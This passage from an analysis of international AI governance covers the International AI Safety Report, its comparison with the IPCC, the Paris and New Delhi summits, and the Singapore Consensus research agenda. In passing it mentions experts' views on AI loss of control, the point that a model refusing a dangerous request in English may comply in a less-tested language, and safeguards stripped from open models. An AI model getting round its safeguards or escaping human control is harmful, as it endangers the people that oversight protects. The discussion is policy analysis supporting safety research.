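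The British government wrote these rules for the first report, but the second seems to have followed much the same procedure. Bengio and colleagues describe the advisers as giving "technical feedback only", and the writers adopted reviewers' comments "where appropriate".

Companies can also comment on the report. Bengio kept them out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to submit evidence because they contribute much of the research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Zhipu reviewed the first full report. OpenAI is listed as a reviewer only for the second, and Zhipu is not on that list. In the interim report's reference list, an asterisk marks any source published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half its authors at AI companies.

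This gives the chair, Bengio, a great deal of control. He has warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's survival, so a sceptic might suspect the report of a bias towards alarm. The choice of contributors partly answers that concern, because Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, two of the best-known critics of predictions of AI catastrophe, worked on both full reports. Kapoor was a writer and Narayanan a senior adviser, though Bengio could have overruled them too.

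Britain also has more influence than having one adviser would suggest. It chose the chair, owns the copyright and houses much of the secretariat in its AI Security Institute. The UK government (2025) has agreed with the other countries to keep providing the secretariat until the report has a suitable long-term international home. Bengio says the government granted the writers complete independence. The limited evidence supports this, but a later British government could find it easier to interfere than an international body would.

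### Evidence without recommendations

The rules also say that the reports "will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations". The writers may conclude that a safeguard often fails, for instance, but not that governments should ban models that rely on it. The rules do not explain why, but Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montréal, says that the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, made the same choice to keep its work from becoming politicised. That is a good reason here too, since China and the United States both nominated advisers to the first report and were unlikely to back the same laws.

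In practice, the reports do not always separate evidence from advice. The interim report concludes that "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to broker consensus" and to spend resources on addressing the risks. Most readers would call that a recommendation, though a very general one. The second report is more careful. It describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. The report leaves the choice to policymakers. It does state that several layers of safeguards are more robust than one, which is a claim about what works, but a minister could reasonably take it as advice. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw credits the report with highlighting "practical approaches" such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

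The choice of topics may influence policy as much as a recommendation would. The first full report had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and market concentration. The second has none of these, because Bengio narrowed it to "emerging risks", those from the most capable systems. The stated reasons are that uncertainty is greatest about these risks and that the UN panel covers broader harms. This is a sensible division of labour, but it repeats the emphasis that critics of Bletchley objected to. It also seems inconsistent with Bengio's complaint to Transformer that people pay too little attention to how AI could create monopolies or help politicians entrench their power.

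### How the reports record disagreement

The first full report's passage on loss of control, meaning that AI systems escape human control with no clear way to regain it, is typical in describing both where experts agree and where they disagree. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that came out of an April 2025 conference, quotes the passage in full. It says the experts broadly agreed that the AI of the time was not capable enough to pose this risk, but differed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because the harm could be so severe.

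The passage usefully separates the experts' agreement about present capabilities from their disagreement about how likely a future loss of control is. But it does not give the number of experts who hold each view, and a minister might reasonably respond differently if one in twenty expected loss of control than if half did. It also does not explain the disagreement. According to the interim report, experts often disagreed about the most serious risks because they had different expectations about how fast AI would advance, what society would do to limit the risks, and how well that would work. Two experts could therefore interpret the same studies in the same way and still give very different odds.

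The second report's summary of the debate on jobs is easier to use. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for the ones AI destroys, while others think that widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that found no effect on total employment but some fall in demand for people starting out in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. This evidence is consistent with both views. If the fall spread to experienced workers and other occupations, the optimistic view would be harder to defend.

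The second report also describes the disagreement about future progress more precisely. In 2024, the report said only that some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The 2026 report adds forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, all of which readers will be able to check against events.

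The government nominees' disagreements go into the footnotes or appendix. The interim report's appendix has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who did not dispute any scientific finding in either. In one, Seoighe called the tone "excessively negative" and said it might weaken the report's effect on policymakers by suggesting that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. In the other, Seoighe asked for more on democracy, education and the information people rely on, and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

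The other 31 advisers recorded no objections, but their reasons are unclear. They may have agreed with the text, or Bengio may have addressed their objections in earlier drafts. Some may not have wanted to put an objection on record.

### Comparison with the climate panel

When the UK government published the rules, it said they drew on best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) also describes the AI report as inspired by the IPCC's reports. The AI report differs from the IPCC's mainly in who makes the final decisions about its content.

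The IPCC's scientists write long assessments, each with a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then meet, usually for a week or more, and must approve each sentence of the summary by consensus. The scientists attend and can refuse a change that the underlying chapters don't support. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them line by line.

| | AI Safety Report | IPCC |
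|---|---|---|
| Chair | Commissioned by Britain | Elected by member governments |
| Writers | Chosen by the chair | Chosen by an elected bureau, largely from nominations |
| Last word on the summary | The chair | Governments, by consensus, with scientists present |
| A government that objects | Can have its nominee's view noted | Can hold up a sentence |
| Time between full reports | About a year | Five years or more |

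Governments that approve the summary find it hard to dispute later. In 2021, governments including those of major oil exporters approved the sentence "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land." A delegate who questions this at a climate negotiation now has to explain why their government accepted it. The AI report can't be used in this way because its disclaimer says that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Any of them can treat an unwelcome finding as the opinion of some scientists.

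Governments also use their power to remove material. In 2014 they stripped an IPCC summary of charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the charts stayed in the longer report. At a similar session on AI, delegates would probably argue over any sentence that compared American and Chinese models or made open release look dangerous.

Delay would be a bigger problem for AI than it is for the climate. The physics of warming changes little during negotiations, but Bengio's first full report was out of date before it was printed. If approval had taken another six months, ministers would have approved a description of models that companies had already replaced. Governments might still be able to approve a few slow-changing findings every few years, such as that current safety tests can miss dangerous capabilities, and leave the rest to the scientists.

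The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which the UN panel would have a council of 40 states alongside its expert committee, to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy. The IPCC and the AI report also differ in how they handle conflicts of interest. An article in Tech Policy Press notes that a standing IPCC committee reviews confidential disclosures from individuals. The rules for the AI report call for openness about contributors' interests but set up no such committee.

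### Whether consensus understates risk

Critics of the IPCC have long argued that its search for consensus makes it too cautious, and their best-known example is sea level. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and Antarctica would flow into the sea faster than before, because scientists could not yet model this well enough to agree on a figure. The IPCC disclosed the omission in its summary, but the range was easier to remember than the caveat. Its next assessment, in 2013, included faster ice flow and projected a rise of 26 to 82 centimetres for a similar period.

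In 2007, the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that the emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to the expected outcome and away from extreme ones. Policymakers need to know about the extremes, since an unlikely disaster may justify more precaution than a likely but minor harm. In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, including Oppenheimer, suggested that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint. If this is right, a report could understate a risk even if governments had no veto over it.

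The AI report avoids some of this because it doesn't have to reach a single answer. Its passage on loss of control covers both the experts who expect disaster and those who find it implausible. However, the report summarises published evidence, which arrives late in a fast-moving field. Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". A cautious summary written a year earlier would have included little about them, whether or not they were already real.

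Some evidence suggests that experts have underestimated AI. In the note on o3, Bengio wrote that the model had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. But this is evidence about capabilities, and a more capable model does not always do more harm. Seoighe complained that the interim report was too gloomy. Few of the predicted harms have been measured yet, so nobody can say with confidence whether the series has overstated or understated the risks.

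### The United States withholds its support

The first full report listed Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce as the American adviser. The abstract of the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), gives the number of nominating nations as 29, and the United States is the one missing. The report's phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" obscures the change a little. It is true only if one counts the EU, the OECD and the UN, whereas the first report had 30 countries without them.

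The change of president does not fully explain this. President Trump took office in January 2025, but the UK government's list of advisers for the *International AI Safety Report*, updated that July, still included an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. The Commerce Department did not reply when a journalist asked why.

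The administration may have objected to something in the text, or it may not have wanted to back any international report. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. The second explanation seems more likely to me than a lack of interest in the risks, since the administration has kept testing frontier models at home.

The refusal had little practical effect. American researchers still worked on the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. Because the chair has the final say, Bengio could publish without American approval. Under the IPCC's procedure, American delegates could have delayed the summary or bargained over its wording. But the report lost the backing of the government best placed to act on it, since most of the leading developers are based in the United States.

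### Who has used the report

Other experts have used the International AI Safety Report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws research proposals from it, but Bengio sits on that document's steering committee, so this is not independent evidence of influence. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, calls the first full report a scientific foundation for policymaking. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the second report alongside the UN panel's preliminary report.

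Governments have also found the report useful, sometimes to support what they were already doing. Ministers from Britain, France, India and South Korea have written forewords to various editions. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, highlighted the second report's coverage of China's AI safety framework and of the commitments by 17 Chinese companies.

There is much less evidence that the report changed a decision. The European Code of Practice came out six months after the first full report and covers some of the same risks. But Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code, and Daniel Privitera, the report's lead writer, was a vice-chair of that group. They could have brought the same ideas to the Code without the report. The second report describes companies' safety frameworks and the first laws to require them, so on this subject it followed policy rather than leading it.

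The rule against recommendations makes any influence the report has harder to trace, because there is no list of proposals to compare with later laws. Better evidence would be a law or code that relies on one of its findings, or an official who can say which decision the report changed. Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect the New Delhi summit to produce treaties, but that such events help countries coordinate informally.

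## The Paris and New Delhi summits, 2025 and 2026

The two full editions of the International AI Safety Report each came out shortly before a summit. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in the week of 16 February 2026. At both, the hosts shifted the agenda from the dangers of the most capable models to jobs, energy, development and access to the technology. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, but a year later both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, along with China, Russia and 86 other countries.

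### What Paris added to the agenda

Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists five themes for the Paris summit: AI in the public interest; jobs; innovation and culture; trust; and global governance of AI. Safety, the main subject at Bletchley, was now part of the trust theme. The preparation was longer and more open than for Bletchley, which Matt Clifford had about ten weeks to prepare. The Indian and French officials Singh and Verdier report in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that their working group on governance met for seven months and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations.

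The summit's main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories name six priorities, including closing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and making AI environmentally sustainable. They also report that founding members have launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI, to help fund and build shared data, models and computing. They welcome an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and support a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

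They were much less specific about safety. They called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential" to cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. They did not ask whether the companies had kept these commitments, although the Seoul deadline for publishing safety frameworks fell at this summit. The only risk they pledged to keep addressing was to "information integrity", roughly whether people can trust what they read and see. A note in the copy in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses, as at earlier summits, so it does not cover military AI.

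### Two refusals and a Chinese signature

Officials finished the statement before leaders arrived at the Paris summit. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, went to EU delegations as a text "to be adopted", with only a minor change to its title. The United States and Britain may have tried to change earlier drafts, but by the time the summit opened they could only accept or reject the text.

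The American government never set out its objections clause by clause. Vice-President J. D. Vance came closest to explaining them in a speech in Paris, three weeks after President Trump took office. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a young industry and insisted that AI must stay free of ideological bias. A year later the White House science adviser, Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, described the speech as an attempt to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity". That can't be the whole reason for the refusal, because the French hosts had already moved the agenda a long way in that direction. The administration more likely disliked what the French had put in place of safety. The statement's title includes the word "inclusive", and its signatories endorsed two new United Nations bodies on AI and called for a global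 reflection that would cover human rights, gender equality and sustainable development.

Britain's stated reasons were nearly the opposite. A government spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions about national security. Taken at face value, this is a complaint that the text said too little. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which mentions neither global governance nor national security. Britain may have declined to sign in Paris because it was reluctant to break with a new American administration in its first weeks. Or officials may have reasoned that the New Delhi text contained so few commitments that it didn't need to be clear about how to carry them out, though neither explanation fits the spokesperson's statement very well.

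China signed the Paris statement. It conceded as little as it had at Bletchley, and more of the text suited it. The signatories called for helping developing countries build their own AI and supported a role for the UN, where China has a vote and many supporters. They also listed the 2025 World AI Conference, which China hosts in Shanghai, among the events for following up on the summit.

Six of the 28 countries at Bletchley are missing from the list of Paris signatories: the United States and the United Kingdom, which refused to sign, and Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. New signatories still more than doubled the total to 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission.

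People who cared most about safety, the original subject, were disappointed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency at the next one. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) write in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the vision of a "safety" summit had "diluted over time". They work with the AI Now Institute, which is mainly concerned with the power of AI companies, so people worried about catastrophe were not the only ones to complain. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was on the other side. According to the United Nations, he told the summit that most developing nations were "left out in the cold" while a few companies and countries raced ahead, and that the world must not divide into AI "haves" and "have-nots". Governments of the "have-nots" probably saw little relevance in discussing how to test a model they could neither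 build nor afford.

### New Delhi

India built its summit around that concern. Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* gives the attendance as about 600,000 people in person, with delegations from more than 100 countries. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives just over 1,000 for Paris and 100 for Bletchley. These figures are not directly comparable, because India's summit was the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation, and it had a large trade exhibition alongside it. Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* (2026) reports over 500,000 "footfalls", which normally means entries through the gate. If the official figure also counts entries, and the average visitor came on three days, about 200,000 people attended. That would still make it by far the largest of the four summits, but the number of people negotiating was probably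 similar to that in Paris.

The organisers divided the work into seven pillars, which they called chakras, under the headings people, planet and progress. The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has a short passage on each pillar and attaches at least one initiative to it.

| Pillar, as named in the declaration | Initiative |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | A charter on spreading access to basic AI resources |
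| Economic Growth and Social Good | A collection of successful uses of AI for other countries to copy |
| Secure and Trusted AI | A shared library of tools, benchmarks and best practices, with a guidance note |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
| Access for Social Empowerment | A platform for exchanging experience |
| Human Capital | Principles on retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development |
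| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Principles on efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

A developing country could use several of these. A health ministry that wants to screen for tuberculosis with AI, for example, would save a lot of time by seeing how another ministry had done it. But the governments promised no money, computing time or staff for any of the seven in the declaration.

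Much of the week's business had little to do with the declaration. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Two Indian groups, Reliance and Adani, had announced $210 billion between them, but Reliance's share was spread over seven years and Adani's ran to 2035. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led semiconductor supply-chain alliance meant to counter China. Some policymakers told Nolan that the summit felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

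China endorsed the declaration but had little presence at the summit, which clashed with Chinese New Year. One participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent".

### Why the number of endorsers varies

News reports put the number of endorsers between 86 and 91. These figures rarely contradict each other, because reporters counted different things on different days.

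On Friday 20 February, the day the summit was due to end, Vaishnaw said that more than 70 had signed the declaration and that he hoped to pass 80. He was holding the text back for a day because "we are just trying to maximise the number", according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). By Saturday evening there were 88 signatories, made up of 86 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted the countries and organisations separately. The state broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026) correctly reported 88 "countries and international organisations", but ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration*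 (2026) wrongly reported 88 countries.

IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala later joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February. The copy on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it evidently dates from between updates. The foreign ministry's list has since added Colombia and now has 92 names, made up of 90 countries and two organisations.

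Russia and Ukraine both signed in New Delhi, as did Israel and Iran. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye did not sign. The number of African countries rose from three at Bletchley to seven in Paris and twelve in New Delhi, but South Africa and Nigeria, two of the continent's largest economies, signed in Paris and not in New Delhi.

### What the companies promised in New Delhi

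On 19 February a group of companies announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The fullest list, from the consultancy The Asia Group, consists of seven companies that had signed at Seoul (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian developers (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). It has no Chinese companies.

The companies have committed to publishing anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They will also improve the testing of their systems in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the testing commitment, under which companies and governments will work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for those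 languages. Each company keeps "flexibility" over its tools and methods of evaluation.

The commitment on usage statistics probably changed little at the largest developers, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both published such statistics in 2025. The testing commitment is more promising. Developers test mostly in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in a language with less training data. Better tests in Hindi or Swahili would therefore help both people who want a useful assistant and people who worry about misuse, which no other outcome of the New Delhi summit clearly does. But if every company picks its own methods, nobody will be able to compare the results.

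Neither commitment has a deadline or requires companies to produce a specific document, so it would be hard to count who has kept them the way METR counted safety frameworks after Seoul. Safety specialists had differing opinions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, told Nolan it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control with more urgency than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

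### Three declarations compared

The Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts are short enough to compare word by word.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 28, later 29 | 58 | 90 |
| Uses of "risk" or "risks" | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Risks named | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation, bias, loss of privacy | Harm to information integrity | None |
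| Typical verbs | "Resolve" (4 times) | "Have launched", "reaffirmed", "will keep addressing" | "Take note" (6 times), "recognize" (6 times) |
| Dates | Meet again in 2024 | Four events named for follow-up | None |
| Follow-up | Existing forums, later summits, a research network | Public interest AI platform, energy observatory, two UN bodies | Voluntary platforms and networks |
| Uses of "voluntary" | 0 | 1 | 10 |

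Counting words is a crude method. None of these texts is binding, so the Bletchley governments were acting as voluntarily as those in New Delhi, though their declaration mentioned it less often. The single "voluntary" in the Paris text refers to commitments from the earlier summits.

The verbs in a summit declaration indicate how firmly governments have committed themselves. A government that "resolves" to do something announces an intention, and other governments can later ask what became of it. Diplomats use "take note" to acknowledge that something exists without approving it, so a government that took note of India's charter on AI resources has not endorsed the charter or agreed to follow it. The strongest promise in the New Delhi text is that participants "will work to foster shared understanding", and even this is qualified by the phrase "while respecting national sovereignty".

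The Paris text is the most concrete of the three about institutions, and only New Delhi's is vaguer about danger. At Bletchley, the governments described possible catastrophe in some detail and promised to keep talking. In Paris, they said almost nothing about catastrophe but had set up a few institutions, so the series was not a steady decline from Bletchley.

In New Delhi the governments dropped most of what was distinctive about both earlier texts. The declaration doesn't contain the words "safe", "safety", "inclusive", "sustainable", "governance", "transparency" or "human rights". Some reports missed this. Nolan describes the declaration as built on "inclusive, human-centric" principles, and Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum* credits it with an emphasis on transparency and usage data that is actually in the company commitments. Critics did notice the omission of human rights, as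 JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports. The Paris signatories had also wanted to avoid market concentration, which the New Delhi text doesn't mention, although by Nolan's account the United States and China together control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

No official body is responsible for tracking the New Delhi initiatives. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, has said it will track the commitments from all four summits. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) points out that New Delhi created no means of enforcement either, and leaves later meetings to decide whether global norms should be voluntary, binding or a mixture.

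### What the negotiators changed

One draft of the New Delhi text is public, but it shows little about what each side gave up because it is almost identical to the text that governments adopted on 21 February. The Council of the European Union sent the draft to member states' delegations on 10 February, nine days before the date that the declaration gives for the gathering (*AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). The only changes in the adopted text were "complimentarily" to "complementarity", "fostering" to "foster", "centered" to the British spelling, an added comma, and a completed list of endorsers, which had been blank. The copy that the Council circulated on 13 February, for the European Commission to endorse on the Union's behalf, has the same wording as the draft.

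The ministers and leaders who came to New Delhi spent the extra day collecting signatures for a declaration that had been ready for more than a week, so they did not meaningfully negotiate it. The substantive bargaining must have happened earlier. The Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) shows that on 15 January the European Commission was asking for permission to join the talks, less than four weeks before the text was finished. The draft of 10 February is also labelled "revised", so there was at least one earlier version.

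That version isn't public, but the names of the pillars give a clue to what happened. IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, calls two of them "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" on its summit website. India Tribune's *‘India-AI Impact Summit’ to focus on 7 Chakras* (2026) reports that an official statement used the same names on 8 February. In the draft two days later, they are "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". The negotiators may have changed the names before 8 February, since the publicity could have lagged behind them.

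Both substitutions would have suited the Trump administration, which objects to "inclusion" as a political programme. By then, the American and British governments had also dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. This evidence is circumstantial, and nobody involved has confirmed that the changes were made to suit Washington. India may have made them on its own initiative, guessing what the Americans would accept.

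Other evidence suggests that the wording mattered to the United States. Kratsios told delegates at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026), and the United States then endorsed a global declaration on AI. It could do both because the declaration didn't contain the word "governance". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* interprets the endorsement more hopefully, as a possible sign that the administration is open to cooperation if it is voluntary and non-binding.

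### Safety or access

Critics of the New Delhi text think India gained wide support by dropping content. Amba Kak, one of AI Now's directors, called it "another round of generic voluntary promises". In an AFP report published by Khaleej Times as *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, Kak argued that the American endorsement, after the refusal in Paris, showed the agenda to be "one that is AI-industry approved". The other texts from these years fit a trade-off between support and content. The Paris Call of November 2026, in which signatories do discuss shutting models down, opened with six governments as signatories.

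Defenders reply that the old agenda was narrow and that most of the world never asked for it. Brookings says the focus moved from safety to spreading the technology because of a widespread desire to take part in AI and a fear of being shut out. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Nolan that away from the cameras there was "real hunger" for AI that is open-source, sovereign and suited to local cultures. Twenty-eight governments had set the agenda at Bletchley, and most of them had no frontier developer to regulate. The rest of the world had good reason to ask why a meeting about AI should focus on the problems of a dozen companies. Rules on dangerous models will eventually need the cooperation of countries that host data centres or buy the models, and those countries are more likely to cooperate if they have gained something from earlier meetings.

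This is a good argument for putting access on the agenda, but it doesn't explain why the New Delhi text is so weak, because the passages on access are as weak as the passage on security. If India had traded safety for development, we would expect the text to include commitments to development, such as a set amount of computing time for poorer countries or a fund to pay for it. Instead, the governments took note of a voluntary and non-binding charter. They had been firmer about access in Paris, where they had at least launched a platform.

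The New Delhi wording was most likely weaker because India wanted the United States to endorse the text, and the United States would only endorse one that left out governance. The number of countries does not explain the change. Of the 58 countries that signed in Paris, 51, including China, also endorsed the New Delhi text. They had accepted language on human rights, market concentration and the UN's role a year earlier, so most of them would presumably have endorsed a similar text again. Only some of the 39 newcomers, if any, needed the weaker wording. Russia, Iran or Saudi Arabia may have objected to parts of the Paris language, and the American objections are on record.

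Whether that was a good bargain depends on how much one values an American signature on such a text. The signature kept the United States, home to most of the leading developers, in the series, but the United States gave up nothing by signing. Kratsios was in New Delhi to promote what he called "sovereign AI capability", by which he meant that countries should build on American technology. A declaration in favour of wide adoption helps a country with models to sell. Guterres's "have-nots" could end up with plenty of access to AI and no say over it. Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral raised that problem in his keynote, saying that every government and hospital needs its own control of "the turn-on and turn-off button".

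The critics overstate how much there was to lose. The Bletchley undertakings were repeatedly qualified with "as appropriate", and no government had to change a policy because of them. The main loss since then is the shared description of the danger. That description had some value, since a government that has endorsed the phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm" can be reminded of it, and the United States and China have never withdrawn their endorsements. But in New Delhi 90 countries, most of which had not been at Bletchley, endorsed a text on AI with no such description, and they would have to be asked again to endorse one.

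## The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research

While governments said less and less about safety at the summits in Paris and New Delhi, Singapore's government asked scientists the narrower question of what research would make AI safer. It held its first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety on 26 April 2025, about ten weeks after the Paris summit, and a second on 18 and 19 May 2026. Each drew more than 100 participants and led to an edition of the Singapore Consensus, a shared research agenda. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan both, told Euronews (2025) that Paris had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

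Singapore also had its own reasons to host. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) said that the country could not outspend its rivals on AI and hoped to attract researchers and companies by being a place where people can trust AI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean regulator, ran the exchanges. In 2026 it shared the secretariat with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the Future of Life Institute.

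A committee of eight researchers planned the first exchange. All eight stayed for the second, and six people joined them.

| Members' institutions | Committee, 2025 | Committee, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | 5 |
| United States | 3 | 4 |
| Singapore | 1 | 3 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 |

The original eight included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The newcomers included Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had staff among the contributors in both years. The Chinese contributors came mostly from universities and research institutes in 2025, but in 2026 they also included staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. The British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes took part in both years,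 but neither list includes anyone from the American one.

### How the contributors reached a common text

The committee drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* before the first meeting, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and research agendas published by companies, universities and government institutes. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text several times. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe much the same procedure for the second edition, with participants from 13 countries instead of 11. Neither edition reports a vote. Contributors spoke for themselves, so a Huawei or OpenAI employee's name on the list does not commit the company to anything.

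Consensus in the Singapore reports therefore means that a topic survived several rounds of comment by people willing to appear as contributors. This is a weaker test than the IPCC's, where any government can delay approval of a sentence. The Singapore reports also have no section for dissenting views, and they record less disagreement than the International AI Safety Report, whose advisers can put an objection in a footnote. The conclusion of the 2026 edition mentions "some points of disagreement" and names one, which is that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research.

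This is a big exception for a document with "priorities" in its title. A researcher who thinks a topic is vital and one who thinks it is minor can both accept a list that contains it. According to the 2025 edition, its writers tried to be inclusive of suggested research topics, and adding a topic is an easy way to settle an argument. But a list that includes everyone's topic gives limited help to a funder who can pay for only three projects. The 2026 edition is somewhat more useful because it identifies urgent research in seven policy areas, such as cyberattacks and child safety, though it does not rank those areas.

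The organisers had also set out to find agreement. They wrote on the event's website that *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus" on important areas of research. They made agreement easier by inviting people who already worked on AI safety or its governance and by leaving AI policy out of scope.

Another report from 2025 suggests how much it mattered that the consensus left out policy. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who both contributed to the consensus, led a study that covered policy for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, that November. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025) calls for a system centred on the United Nations and criticises countries that seek strategic advantage through export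 controls. American officials would be very unlikely to welcome that text, whereas a list of research topics doesn't require anyone to take a side on chip export controls.

The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus says that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years". The New Delhi Declaration, from February 2026, does not mention risk.

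### Three areas of research, then four

The 2025 edition sorts research into three areas, roughly in the order a developer would need the results. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area.

| Area | Main question | Example of an open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | How likely is a harm, and how bad would it be? | Tests that predict how a system behaves in real use |
| Development | Did the developer specify the right behaviour, and does the system meet the specification? | Safeguards that survive when users modify an openly released model |
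| Control | Can people notice and stop harmful behaviour after release? | Oversight when developers use AI to supervise other AI |
| Societal resilience (from 2026) | Can society cope when prevention fails? | Ways to share reports of serious incidents |

The 2025 Singapore Consensus treated resilience as a subsection of control. Resilience was moved out of that section in the later version because incidents in the following year had shown that prevention was not enough. DNA synthesis illustrates the difference between prevention and resilience. A developer can try to stop its model from explaining how to make a dangerous virus. If that fails, a company that sells synthetic DNA can still screen its orders and refuse to supply the material. Screening helps whichever model the attacker used, including one that somebody downloaded and stripped of its safeguards.

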